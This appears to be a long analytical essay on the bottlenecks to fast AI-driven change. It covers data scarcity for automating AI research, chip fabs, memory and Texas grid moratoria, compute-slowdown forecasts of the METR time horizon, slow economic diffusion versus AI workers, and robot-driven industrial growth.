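The optimists in Transformer's article expect AI systems to solve this problem themselves. They think that once AI has automated its own research, it could invent a learning method as efficient as a person's within months, working mostly with synthetic data, meaning examples that AI systems generate. It could then learn other jobs from a small amount of real data. Reed told Transformer that the need for data would add several years to this.

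Forethought published its case for the optimists in September. It assessed separately how far data would delay the automation of AI research, rapid progress inside a data centre, and deployment across the economy, and accepted that the delay to the first could be significant.

In 2024 Epoch AI forecast that developers would run out of new public text between 2026 and 2032 (O'Brien, 2024, *The AI gold rush is hitting a ‘bottleneck’ that could spell disaster*). Forethought thinks that limited text is already reducing the gains from training larger models, although reinforcement learning has kept up the overall pace of progress. Public code is also far more plentiful than records of researchers choosing experiments. If training on one kind of task does little to improve performance on others, a laboratory may have to create data for most parts of AI research.

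Reed expects that to be slow. AI research depends on many skills that people learn through experience, from designing experiments to running huge computing clusters and making the chips inside them. Even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, he thinks it would take months to record enough data. He also expects that the first attempt to train on the data would fail, and that researchers would need more time to learn how to use it.

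AI companies are better placed to solve this problem for their own research than for a chip factory. The experts are on their staff and already work with the agents. When a researcher corrects an agent partway through a task, the company gets a record of the mistake and a better choice. OpenAI's researchers still step in often, so these records should be plentiful. The records are most useful for decisions whose results are known soon. A company chooses research programmes much less often and may wait a year to see the result, so it will have few examples for teaching a model to choose them well.

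### Progress inside a data centre

Forethought thinks rapid progress could begin when a company's AI systems, without any human researchers, would make about as much progress as its researchers would without modern AI. From then on, it doesn't expect the quantity of data to matter much, because better software reduces both the data and the computation a model needs, and a laboratory can reuse the same data in many experiments. Some improvements only help in larger training runs, but Forethought counts that as a shortage of compute.

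Forethought expects two other problems with data. Models are good at using the Transformer design because people have written millions of tutorials, discussions and programs about it. When AI systems invent a replacement, nobody will have written anything about it, so the next models may be worse at using the new design than the old one. Forethought calls this the paradigm tax. A company could have AI systems write a large collection of examples, but that takes time and chips.

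The other problem is data quality. Laboratories now improve it by paying better experts and copying more difficult human work. Once models are better than the experts, AI systems will have to produce better examples than any that exist. They could do this by reasoning longer about each answer, or by setting problems that are difficult to solve but easy to check.

Forethought argues that data problems would slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose AI would otherwise take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If poor data made each step take 50% longer, they would take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second step would still be much faster than the first. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

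That reply depends on how fast progress would have accelerated anyway, and on the handicap staying about the same. In the example, the second step would be as slow as the first only if it took six times as long as it otherwise would. But if the steps would otherwise take four months and three months, a handicap that rose from 1.5 to 2 would make both take six months, cancelling the acceleration. The handicap could grow if each generation trained on AI-written material that people were less able to check, or shrink if AI systems became able to learn from fewer examples.

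One reader of Forethought's essay suggested that AI may need roughly human sample efficiency before progress can accelerate, because research taste has to keep up with a changing field. Forethought assumes that AI can make up for learning slowly with many more copies, faster thinking and more knowledge.

Synthetic data works best where answers are easy to check. A model can write many maths problems, and the developer can keep only those whose answers pass a check. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, which worked because the rules determine who has won. But with current methods, models trained only on synthetic data often do worse than models that also train on human data. Snorkel's chief executive expects all useful training data to need some human input and some automation for the foreseeable future. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement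 learning, and Khurram Javed go further, calling synthetic data "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. They think the world is too complex for any simulator and that AI has to keep learning from its own experience. Their new company is trying to build such systems, and its success would be better evidence for their view than their prediction is.

### Learning other jobs

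After a period of rapid progress inside a data centre, companies would have trained AI mainly to do AI research, so it would still lack examples of most other work. Forethought expects that by then AI would learn new jobs at least as efficiently as people do. Forethought isn't sure that better training algorithms alone would achieve this, but companies could also improve in-context learning, generate synthetic data from a little real data, or search for entirely new kinds of AI.

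Forethought argues that learning methods transfer much better than trained models do, so a method developed on digital tasks may also work in a messy workplace. For example, the method behind AlphaZero works for both chess and Go, even though a model trained to play chess can't play Go. A company could develop a new method on maths and code, then test whether it also works for training a model to use accounting software or play a complicated video game.

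Reed has a stronger objection, which is that even an efficient learner needs feedback. An AI system could get better and better at a simulated election without getting any better at winning votes. Some of the information it needs doesn't exist yet, such as how customers will react to a product that nobody has sold. Transfer between digital tasks would show that a method can learn quickly from good feedback, but someone would still have to supply that feedback for each job. How difficult this is depends on the work:

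| Work | How to check the result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Maths and coding | Check a proof or run tests | Tests can miss poor design |
| Routine office software | Compare with a known answer | Someone has to build a realistic copy |
| Legal drafting, consulting, design | Ask experts, or a model with their rubric | Experts are expensive and models can exploit rubrics |
| Housework and factory work | Have a robot try it | Each attempt takes time and may break something |
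| Business strategy, slowing ageing | Wait for the outcome | It can take years or decades |

Forethought thinks companies could gather examples quickly if everyone cooperated. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI could be trained on more than 300 years of work in that job. This could work well for handling insurance claims, where a worker completes many cases in four months. For business strategy, the recordings would show managers making thousands of decisions but almost none of the results. Recording more managers wouldn't help, because the results would take just as long to arrive.

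Companies may also refuse to share their data because a model trained on it could help their competitors. Forethought suggests that an AI company could pay a very high price for the data, or fine-tune a model that only the data's owner can use. The second option seems more realistic, but each model would then learn from one company's experience instead of the whole industry's.

Forethought gives an example of how a sale could fail even if everyone would gain from it. Three companies each earn $1 a year. If all three sold their data, the industry would earn $9. If only two sold, it would earn $5, of which the holdout would get $4, so no two companies would want to sell without the third. But if all three agreed to sell, at least one would get $3 or less and would do better by holding out for $4. Even so, Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within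 a year of the rapid progress. Companies would have to agree to these deals quickly, as well as adopt the technology.

Physical work is likely to take longer. The largest open dataset of robot demonstrations contains only 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*. That is less than two years of full-time work for one person. The startup Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free so it could record its cleaners and sell the footage to robotics companies. Simulation helps with some skills, and the robotics company Figure used it to teach its robots to walk. Robots that did useful work could collect their own data, but they need a lot of data before they are useful. Self-driving cars had the same problem, and took decades to develop partly because safety limited how quickly developers could test changes on real roads.

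## Chips, electricity and data centres

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft pay for many of the machines that AI systems run on. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that these four companies spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. Some of this spending has little to do with AI. For example, about $28 billion of Amazon's $79 billion went to parts of the company outside its cloud business.

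A company with enough money may still be unable to get the computing power it wants. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data centre capacity. Companies therefore have to order far ahead. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that hadn't yet begun. Meta will start leasing a new site in Texas in 2028 and one in Louisiana in 2029.

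Money could later become the tighter limit. Over the 12 months to September, the four companies had $62 billion of cash left after capital spending, 70% less than a year before. They lost almost $900 billion of market value after publishing their results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report.

### From a design to a finished chip

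Designing a major new chip usually takes a few years. Engineers arrange billions of transistors and simulate how they will behave. AI could shorten this stage more than any other, because nearly all of the work happens on computers and a simulation can score many design choices automatically. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists improvements to the circuits of production chips among the things AI systems have already achieved. But simulations miss some faults, and a fault that appears only in the first physical samples can delay the chip by months.

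TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips to other companies' designs. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that a new factory, or fab, takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. SemiWiki quotes him as saying there are "no shortcuts". A fab that TSMC starts today would therefore reach full output in three to five years.

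TSMC has responded by building about 20 fabs at once, up from four or five in the past, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. Its capital spending will rise from about $41 billion in 2025 to between $60 billion and $64 billion in 2026.

TSMC's new fabs will add little to supply in 2027. Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026), a Chinese report on TSMC's October earnings call, says the building for the company's second Arizona fab is complete and crews are installing the machines, but production won't start until the third quarter of 2027. TSMC also announced another fab in Tainan, Taiwan, which should start production in the first half of 2028. That is less than two years after the announcement, perhaps because TSMC already has a large site there, but fabs reach full output long after they produce their first chips.

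TSMC is trying to get more from its existing fabs by converting machines that make an older generation of chips to make a newer one, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. Even so, TechSoda expected supply to stay tight for about three years.

A finished processor needs advanced packaging, which joins it to its memory on a shared base. Demand for CoWoS, TSMC's main packaging method, is growing by about 80% a year, and TSMC is trying to triple its capacity, according to the technology site t.media. At that rate, demand would triple in about 22 months, so the expansion may do little more than keep up.

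The high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips is also scarce. It consists of memory chips stacked on top of each other so that data reaches the processor quickly. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in large quantities. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that customers had already claimed its entire output for 2026. Micron has said that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much factory capacity as the same amount of ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less capacity for phone and computer memory. New memory factories take years to build, but better software could reduce how much memory a model needs.

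### Better chips and more chips

Faster chip design would increase the supply of compute by getting more computation from each silicon wafer, while faster construction of chip factories (fabs) would increase the number of wafers. A better design helps only after a delay, because the manufacturer has to make and test samples before producing the chip in volume, and it doesn't improve the chips already in use. If AI cut the design of a chip from two years to six months, the chip could arrive 18 months earlier, but a fab started on the same day as the design would still take three to five years to reach full output.

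Which chip is better depends on which input is scarce. If a data centre can't get more electricity, it needs more computation per watt. A chip that is twice as fast but uses twice the power wouldn't raise the site's total computation.

AI can also help existing fabs by scheduling machines better or tracing defects to their cause, but these gains are limited. If a fab's machines stand idle 10% of the time, perfect scheduling raises output by at most 11%. To go much further, the manufacturer needs more machines and more space for them, so it again depends on equipment makers and construction crews.

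### Power, permits and construction

The data centre campus that Oracle is supplying to OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, gives an idea of how long these projects take to build. Construction began in June 2024, and 27 months later, in September 2026, Oracle said that it had taken delivery of six of the eight buildings. According to *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase Project* (Kern, 2026), Epoch AI estimates that those six can use 618 megawatts. That is about as much electricity as half a million American homes use. A campus can start operating before it is finished, so the first useful computing arrives sooner than the 27 months suggest.

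Abilene's power was arranged before the state changed its rules. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told Texas regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the grid until they had audited every project's use of power and water. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand the grid had ever met. About 90% of the requests were for data centres. The grid operator, ERCOT, also postponed Batch Zero, a study to determine how much power each project in an initial group could have.

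Much of the 474 gigawatts will never be built, as the chair of the state's utility commission said in June. Kern notes that a recent law makes developers disclose duplicate requests. The cost also suggests that much of the capacity won't be built. A forum discussion, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, puts a 5-gigawatt campus at $140 billion for computing equipment and $60 billion for buildings, cooling and power, or $40 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the data centres in the Texas queue would cost about $17 trillion, more than 20 times what the four big companies plan to spend in 2026. The queue is therefore a poor measure of the shortage, but it still delays serious projects because ERCOT has to sort them from the rest.

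In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. The agency resumed its reviews in November and soon gave SpaceX an air pollution permit for a $24 billion project, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. Grid connections are separate from these permits. On 3 December ERCOT still planned to finish its audit by 10 December and present the findings a week later, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January, has promised her own moratorium.

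Developers can avoid some of this. The August order exempts projects that generate their own power or lie outside ERCOT's territory, and Kern found that most projects going ahead in Texas have their own power and a customer. But manufacturers still have to make the turbines or other equipment for on-site generation. Developers can also go to another state, though Jacobs points out in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that New York already has a broader moratorium.

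AI could speed up the paperwork. ERCOT's audit has more than 250 questions, and a language model with access to a company's records could draft the answers in minutes. But when the state sent an earlier survey to 377 data centre companies, only 28 replied, and the others probably had reasons other than the time needed to write answers. In early December, only six of more than 400 projects had agreed to publish their answers. AI could also help run a study like Batch Zero, but that study was stopped by a governor's order.

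| Stage | Time or shortage | What AI could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Usually a few years | Layout, simulation, checking | Physical samples and tests |
| Fabrication | 2–3 years to build, 1–2 more to reach full output | Scheduling, finding defects | Machines, buildings, crews |
| Advanced packaging | Demand up about 80% a year | Package design, scheduling | New production lines |
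| Memory | SK Hynix's 2026 output sold by October 2025 | Chip design, software that needs less memory | New factories |
| Grid connection | Texas paused approvals in August 2026 | Applications, grid studies | Power lines, generators, political decisions |
| Data centre construction | Six of eight Abilene buildings in 27 months | Design, ordering, planning the work | Crews and electrical equipment |

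### How much a compute slowdown would delay AI

If these limits slow the growth of compute, AI progress may slow as well. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) tries to estimate by how much. It uses a measure of progress from METR, where Becker works, called the time horizon. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months, and compute also grew at a steady rate.

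The model has two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, E is experiment compute and A is the efficiency of the software. F converts effective compute, AC, into a time horizon. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find at a faster rate as software improves, and a larger λ means that extra experiments help more.

If experiment compute grows at a steady rate, software efficiency ends up growing at λ/β times that rate. Suppose training and experiment compute both grow at rate g. The time horizon then grows at the rate

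γ(1 + λ/β)g,

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share much the same training methods. The horizon rose fairly steadily with training compute, and the estimated γ was about 0.45, so ten times the compute would give a horizon about 2.8 times as long. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Two families are thin evidence, and Whitfill and colleagues don't claim to have settled the matter.

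Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In these projections, growth slows from about 2028. They assumed that spending would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate after 2030, and that computation would keep getting cheaper as quickly as before. Under these assumptions, an AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

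The slowdown delays more demanding milestones by longer because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. Suppose the horizon doubles every 7 months for 28 months, and every 14 months after that. A milestone five doublings away arrives 7 months late, and one eight doublings away arrives 28 months late. The delays are also longer if the levelling off among the largest models is real. In that version of the forecast, AI reaches 50% success on week-long tasks seven years late instead of two.

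The forecast relies on spending plans from 2025, which companies have since raised. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest spenders will probably spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, so the slowdown could start later than the study assumes. The study's estimates of past compute also involve guesses about which chips OpenAI used and how efficiently it used them.

The bigger limitation is that the main model leaves out research labour. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth would still slow the horizon's growth by about 45%. But the study assumes that a large AI workforce can't make up for scarce compute. It estimates the effect of a slowdown in compute growth if there is no software-only acceleration, so it isn't evidence that such an acceleration is impossible.

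Recent progress also fits the model less well. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that discoveries such as large-scale reinforcement learning gave AI companies about two extra years' worth of progress in 2024 and 2025, without compute growing any faster. On this view, capabilities depend less on compute than the older data suggested. But such a discovery could also be a one-off gain that brings every milestone forward and leaves later progress just as dependent on compute. The post's author still expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

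### Progress on the chips that already exist

Even if the supply of new chips stopped growing, a lot of computing power would still be available. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years, so the ones it bought in 2026 could run until about 2032. In a worked example from Astral Codex Ten, a tenth of one training cluster could run 100 million AI researchers.

Algorithmic progress makes those chips more useful. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, divide the yearly growth of effective compute into three factors: 1.5 for cheaper computation, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms. These multiply to about 11-fold growth a year. If investment stopped rising, the other two factors would still give 4.5-fold growth. With no new chips, only the threefold gain from algorithms would remain. Effective compute would then double about 1.6 times a year instead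 of 3.5, which is still fast by the standards of most industries.

The threefold gain might not last if the stock of chips is fixed, because the largest past gains that Gundlach and colleagues found depended on scale. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, software keeps improving when experiment compute stops growing, but each doubling takes longer than the one before, and twice as long if β is 1. A growing AI workforce could counteract this slowdown to the extent that labour can replace experiments.

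### A two-year example

Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute, and the data centres under construction have enough space and power for 100 more units of today's chips in each of the next two years. Nobody can finish more sites in that time. AI then designs a chip that does twice as much computation with the same power, and fabs can make as many of the new chips as they would have made of the old ones.

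| What changes | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| New chips available from the second year | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| New chips available immediately | 100 | 300 | 500 |

With a one-year delay for samples, testing and production, doubling the efficiency of new chips raises total compute after two years by only a third, because half of the compute is still in older chips. The gain grows over time and would reach 60% after four years.

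A software improvement works on old and new chips alike. If a better algorithm halved the computation every task needs, the 300 units in the first row would do the work of 600.

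## From a capable model to a changed economy

A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but changing how they work takes much longer. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the process into four stages: developers build a more capable model, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that each stage has its own speed limits and that better models remove few of them.

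### Inside a firm

Suppose a manufacturer gets 10,000 invoices a month, and a new model can check and pay them. The model can't start yet because it has no access to the firm's records. The invoices arrive by email, the orders are in a database and the warehouse keeps its own list of deliveries. Somebody has to connect the three and decide what the model may see and change. Some rules may exist only in a clerk's head, such as which supplier always bills twice and sends a credit note later. The model may also need fine-tuning on the firm's past decisions.

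The next problem is reliability. If the model gets 99% of invoices right, 100 of the 10,000 it handles each month will be wrong, and the firm won't know which ones. The firm would save very little work if people had to recheck them all, so it needs a more accurate model or a good way to flag doubtful cases. It will probably run the model alongside the clerks at first and count the errors. Rare errors take longest to measure. If one invoice in 10,000 is a clever fraud, a year's trial will include only about a dozen.

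Someone also has to pay for the model's mistakes. If it sends money to a fraudster, the loss could fall on the firm, its bank, the software supplier or the AI developer, and their lawyers will want to agree beforehand on who bears it. Liability already affects how doctors use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but this included tasks like transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Malpractice law, professional codes and medical device rules all give doctors reasons to be careful.

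Even a reliable model may save little until the firm redesigns the work around it. If a manager approves payments once a month, checking invoices in seconds won't get suppliers paid any sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor say such bottlenecks are common, because earlier software already sped up the steps that AI now speeds up, and the remaining slow steps often depend on regulation or other outside constraints. After the redesign, staff need training in the new process, including when to overrule the model.

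Some obstacles are outside the firm's control. Air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology, although everyone involved knows how costly that is. Better technology has existed for decades, so a smarter AI wouldn't by itself solve the problem.

Radiology shows that capable AI doesn't always reduce employment. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet Prospect reports that the clinic has hired 55% more radiologists since Hinton's forecast, which he has withdrawn. One hospital's hiring isn't enough to establish the cause, but radiologists do more than read scans, and faster reading may also lead doctors to order more scans.

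AI can do some of this preparation itself. A coding agent could connect the manufacturer's three systems in an afternoon. OpenAI also sends engineers to help large customers such as John Deere use its models. Steps that need other people's agreement, such as contracts, new working practices and permits, are harder to speed up.

### Steam and electricity

Past technologies also took a long time to change the economy. IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam power produced its main gains in Britain only after 1830, decades after James Watt's engine. At first very few industries used steam. If 5% of an economy doubles its productivity and the rest stays the same, the whole economy gains only about 5%.

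Electrification is the example that Narayanan and Kapoor use most. An unofficial online summary of their *AI as Normal Technology* dates the arrival of electric motors in factories to the 1880s and the large gains in productivity to the 1920s. Narayanan discussed the delay in an interview with the technology publisher O'Reilly. The first factories to electrify replaced their steam engine with one big electric motor, which drove the same shafts and belts as before, so they gained little. Larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of production instead of close to a central shaft. The new layout required new buildings, new jobs and differently trained workers.

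Forty years is probably too long a forecast for office work. Factories also had to wait for power stations to be built, motors to get cheaper and old buildings to wear out, whereas AI reaches offices over their existing internet connections. But offices, like factories, need time to reorganise their work.

### Adoption in 2026

*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of US businesses using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to a Census Bureau survey. The Bureau had changed its question before then, so these figures aren't directly comparable with its older ones. At this rate of half a percentage point a month, half of US businesses would be using AI in a little under five years. It could happen sooner, because adoption often speeds up in the middle. However, the survey counts a business that uses AI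 for one small task the same as one that has reorganized all its work around AI.

Large companies are further ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Companies may be adopting the technology first and reorganising later, or many of the new uses may save too little to matter, or both.

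Hours of use give a better idea of how much work has changed. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, reports that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In another survey, in late 2024, American users said AI saved them 5.4% of their working time, or 1.4% when averaged across all workers. A Danish study found savings of about 3% among users. These figures predate most of today's agents, so they probably understate current use.

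Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which makes a capability available, from diffusion, which happens when people use it for something that matters. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to a thinking model automatically. The example supports their point that diffusion is slow, but it also shows that a better product can quickly increase use when the barrier is having to choose a model from a menu.

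### Decades or years?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, even if AI keeps improving. They argue that products, working practices and regulation delay the economic effect of new capabilities, and that AI can't remove these obstacles by improving its own design. They also expect competition to cancel out the gains in some fields, such as law, where neither side of a lawsuit is better off if both can write ten times as many documents.

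Kapoor and Narayanan add that some kinds of reliability come only from use, as with self-driving cars. They restate the argument in a May 2026 post in *AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), responding to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agreed with them about jobs, because American unemployment was still below 5% and employment and pay were growing even in occupations that seemed vulnerable to AI.

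This evidence can't distinguish slow diffusion from AI that isn't yet good enough to do the jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view, which makes it hard to test in the short run. They acknowledge in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

The opposing view is that a sufficiently capable AI would spread like skilled workers joining firms, rather than like a machine. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, makes this comparison in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), which considers an AI that can do any job a person can, at a competitive cost. Factories had to rebuild to benefit from electric motors. A firm could bring in an AI worker the way it already brings in a new contractor, and keep its existing jobs and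 procedures, because the AI could read the same emails, use the same software and ask a colleague when something was unclear. Binder also points out that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did.

Such a worker would largely solve the problem of the manufacturer's unwritten rules for invoices, because it could learn them the way a new clerk does. Training the staff would also be much easier. Liability and permission to make payments would still need attention, perhaps more than for a person, because a thousand copies of one model can all make the same mistake on the same day. But once one firm has tested the model thoroughly, others can rely on some of that experience, which isn't true of a newly hired clerk.

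So the two sides are partly discussing different systems. Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits the evidence well for current models, which learn poorly on the job. If AI becomes able to learn a job as a person does, much of the historical record becomes a weaker guide. Binder says today's systems are not close to this.

Binder calls a few years of diffusion a "rounding error", because nobody knows whether such an AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair for a forecast of when the economy will change, but a few years could be most of the time the change takes once the AI exists.

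### When physical capacity is scarce

Even if every office adopted AI at once, somebody or something would still have to move, build and repair things. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, model this with two sectors. The physical sector covers work that needs a body in a particular place. It includes surgery and classroom teaching as well as manual labour, and employs about 30% of workers. The intelligence sector covers everything that people or AI can do remotely. Each sector combines labour with its own kind of capital, and workers move to whichever sector pays more. Total output is

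Y = (τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where P is physical output, I is intelligence output and τ is the weight on the physical sector. This is the same CES formula that economists use for labour and compute. Kording and Marinescu set the elasticity of substitution σ at 0.6, making ρ about −0.67, so the two sectors are complements.

If AI keeps growing while P stays fixed, output approaches τ^(1/ρ) × P. With P and I both starting at 1 and their baseline τ of 0.2, the ceiling is about 11 times the starting output. They call this levelling off "intelligence saturation". For example, once a perfect controller is running a car factory at its mechanical limits, more intelligence produces no more cars.

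The ceiling depends heavily on τ. Kording and Marinescu chose a baseline of 0.2 for illustration, and also try 0.35, which lowers the ceiling to about 5, and 0.1, which raises it to about 32. They borrowed σ from estimates for labour and capital in American manufacturing because nobody has measured it for these two sectors. The model therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that gains level off than to any particular ceiling.

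In the same model, workers displaced from remote work by AI crowd into physical jobs, which lowers pay, but plentiful AI also raises pay by making each physical worker more productive. In the baseline simulation, which holds the amount of AI fixed while it takes over more tasks, wages rise at first and later fall. If the amount of AI also doubles every six months and AI takes over all remote work within five years, wages rise quickly and then level off. Extra physical capital helps wages in both cases because it gives displaced workers more machines to use.

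Assuming that physical capacity is fixed is reasonable for a few years. Capital in the American economy grew by only 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, while the price of a given AI task has recently halved about every six months. The assumption is much less safe over decades, and it fails completely if AI can run machines that build more machines.

### What robots can do now

Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for more than 50 years. But they couldn't see or adapt, so engineers had to program every movement in advance at great expense. People have controlled machines from a distance since the late 1940s, first to handle radioactive material and later to work under the sea and perform surgery. Binder concludes that control was always the missing part, and that AI able to do all remote work could supply it.

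Current robots are well short of that. Language models can fly drones and direct robot arms, and robots trained on recordings of people operating them can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with simple grippers. These tasks are easy for people. The lack of training data for physical work is one reason progress is slower than in software.

Humanoid robots are getting cheap. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, sells a child-sized one for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock and replacing a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks, assuming it matches the worker's hourly output and never breaks down. A robot working at a quarter of the speed would take about six months.

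As of May 2025, manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, according to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). The world's stock of robots of all kinds most recently took six years to double, or about 12% growth a year. Going from 100,000 humanoids to 100 million would require ten doublings, which would take 60 years at that pace, or ten years if the number doubled annually.

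Robot production depends on the supply of motors, batteries, sensors and machine tools, and on factories that take one to two years to build. A manufacturer also needs customers, and few will order thousands of robots that can only fold laundry. Binder expects investors to invest heavily in the industry once AI can control robots well. They would compete for the same machine tools and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first.

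### The industrial explosion

In what it calls a rough research note, Forethought argues that physical production could eventually grow far faster than it ever has, because robots can build more robots. It calls this an industrial explosion and expects it to start later and go more slowly than the intelligence explosion. Once a company has trained a capable AI system, it can run millions of copies, but manufacturing the first few million robots would take years, even with a perfect design.

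| Stage | What does the physical work | Estimated growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People following instructions from AI | One-off increase in physical output of about 10 times |
| Autonomous robot factories | Robots and other machines | Stock of robots doubles in about a year at first, then faster |
| Nanotechnology | Microscopic machines | Doubling in days or weeks |

In the first stage, workers might wear cameras and microphones while AI watches and advises each of them. Forethought multiplies three rough factors: workers become about twice as productive, better planning makes firms about three times as productive, and office workers who have lost their jobs double the number of people doing manual work. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to 10.

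This estimate is probably too high. Forethought gets the threefold gain by comparing the best firms with the average, but some of the best firms are ahead because they have better machines, which advice can't supply. Doubling the number of manual workers doubles output only if they also have twice as many tools, vehicles and workshops. In Kording and Marinescu's model, if capital doesn't grow, each additional person who moves into physical work adds less output than the one before.

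For the second stage, one of Forethought's two estimates of the first doubling time is based on American manufacturing, which produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If factories made only more factories and machines, they could produce as much capital as they already have in about two years. Forethought thinks superhuman management could shorten this to a year or less.

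The other estimate starts from a single robot. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year, and a robot that worked day and night at twice the usual pace would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would earn that back in five months. But doubling the number of robots that quickly would mean building factories in weeks, so Forethought lengthens the estimate to between one and two years. It then cuts this to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost. Forethought isn't entirely consistent about the result, and at one point says the first doublings would take a few years.

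Binder gets a similar answer from a more detailed calculation. He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He then works out the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together, each supplying what the rest need, if machines did all the labour. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays. Today's economy grows much more slowly because about four-fifths of output goes to consumption, and building factories that nobody could staff would be pointless. If a robot economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

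The two estimates support each other less than they seem to, because both depend mainly on how much American industry produces per dollar of capital. Both also start from an economy in which robots already do everything. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects total output to take several years to double, while robot production grows from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

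Forethought then expects the doublings to get faster, because manufacturers learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. It estimates from past records in other industries that robots would become half as expensive after their number had doubled between one and five times, and that their number would then double in half the time. If this took three doublings, and the first three took a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that would take three months each. There would be eight times as many robots after three years, 64 times as many after four and a half years, and 512 times as many after five years and three months.

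The history of robot prices looks discouraging but roughly fits this. Kording and Marinescu report that the average industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, after inflation, so the price halved about every 13 years. If the number of robots doubled about every six years over that period, it took roughly two doublings to halve the price. Prices may have fallen slowly because production grew slowly. Or they may have fallen because engineers had 30 years to work on the problem, in which case speeding up production would lower prices much less.

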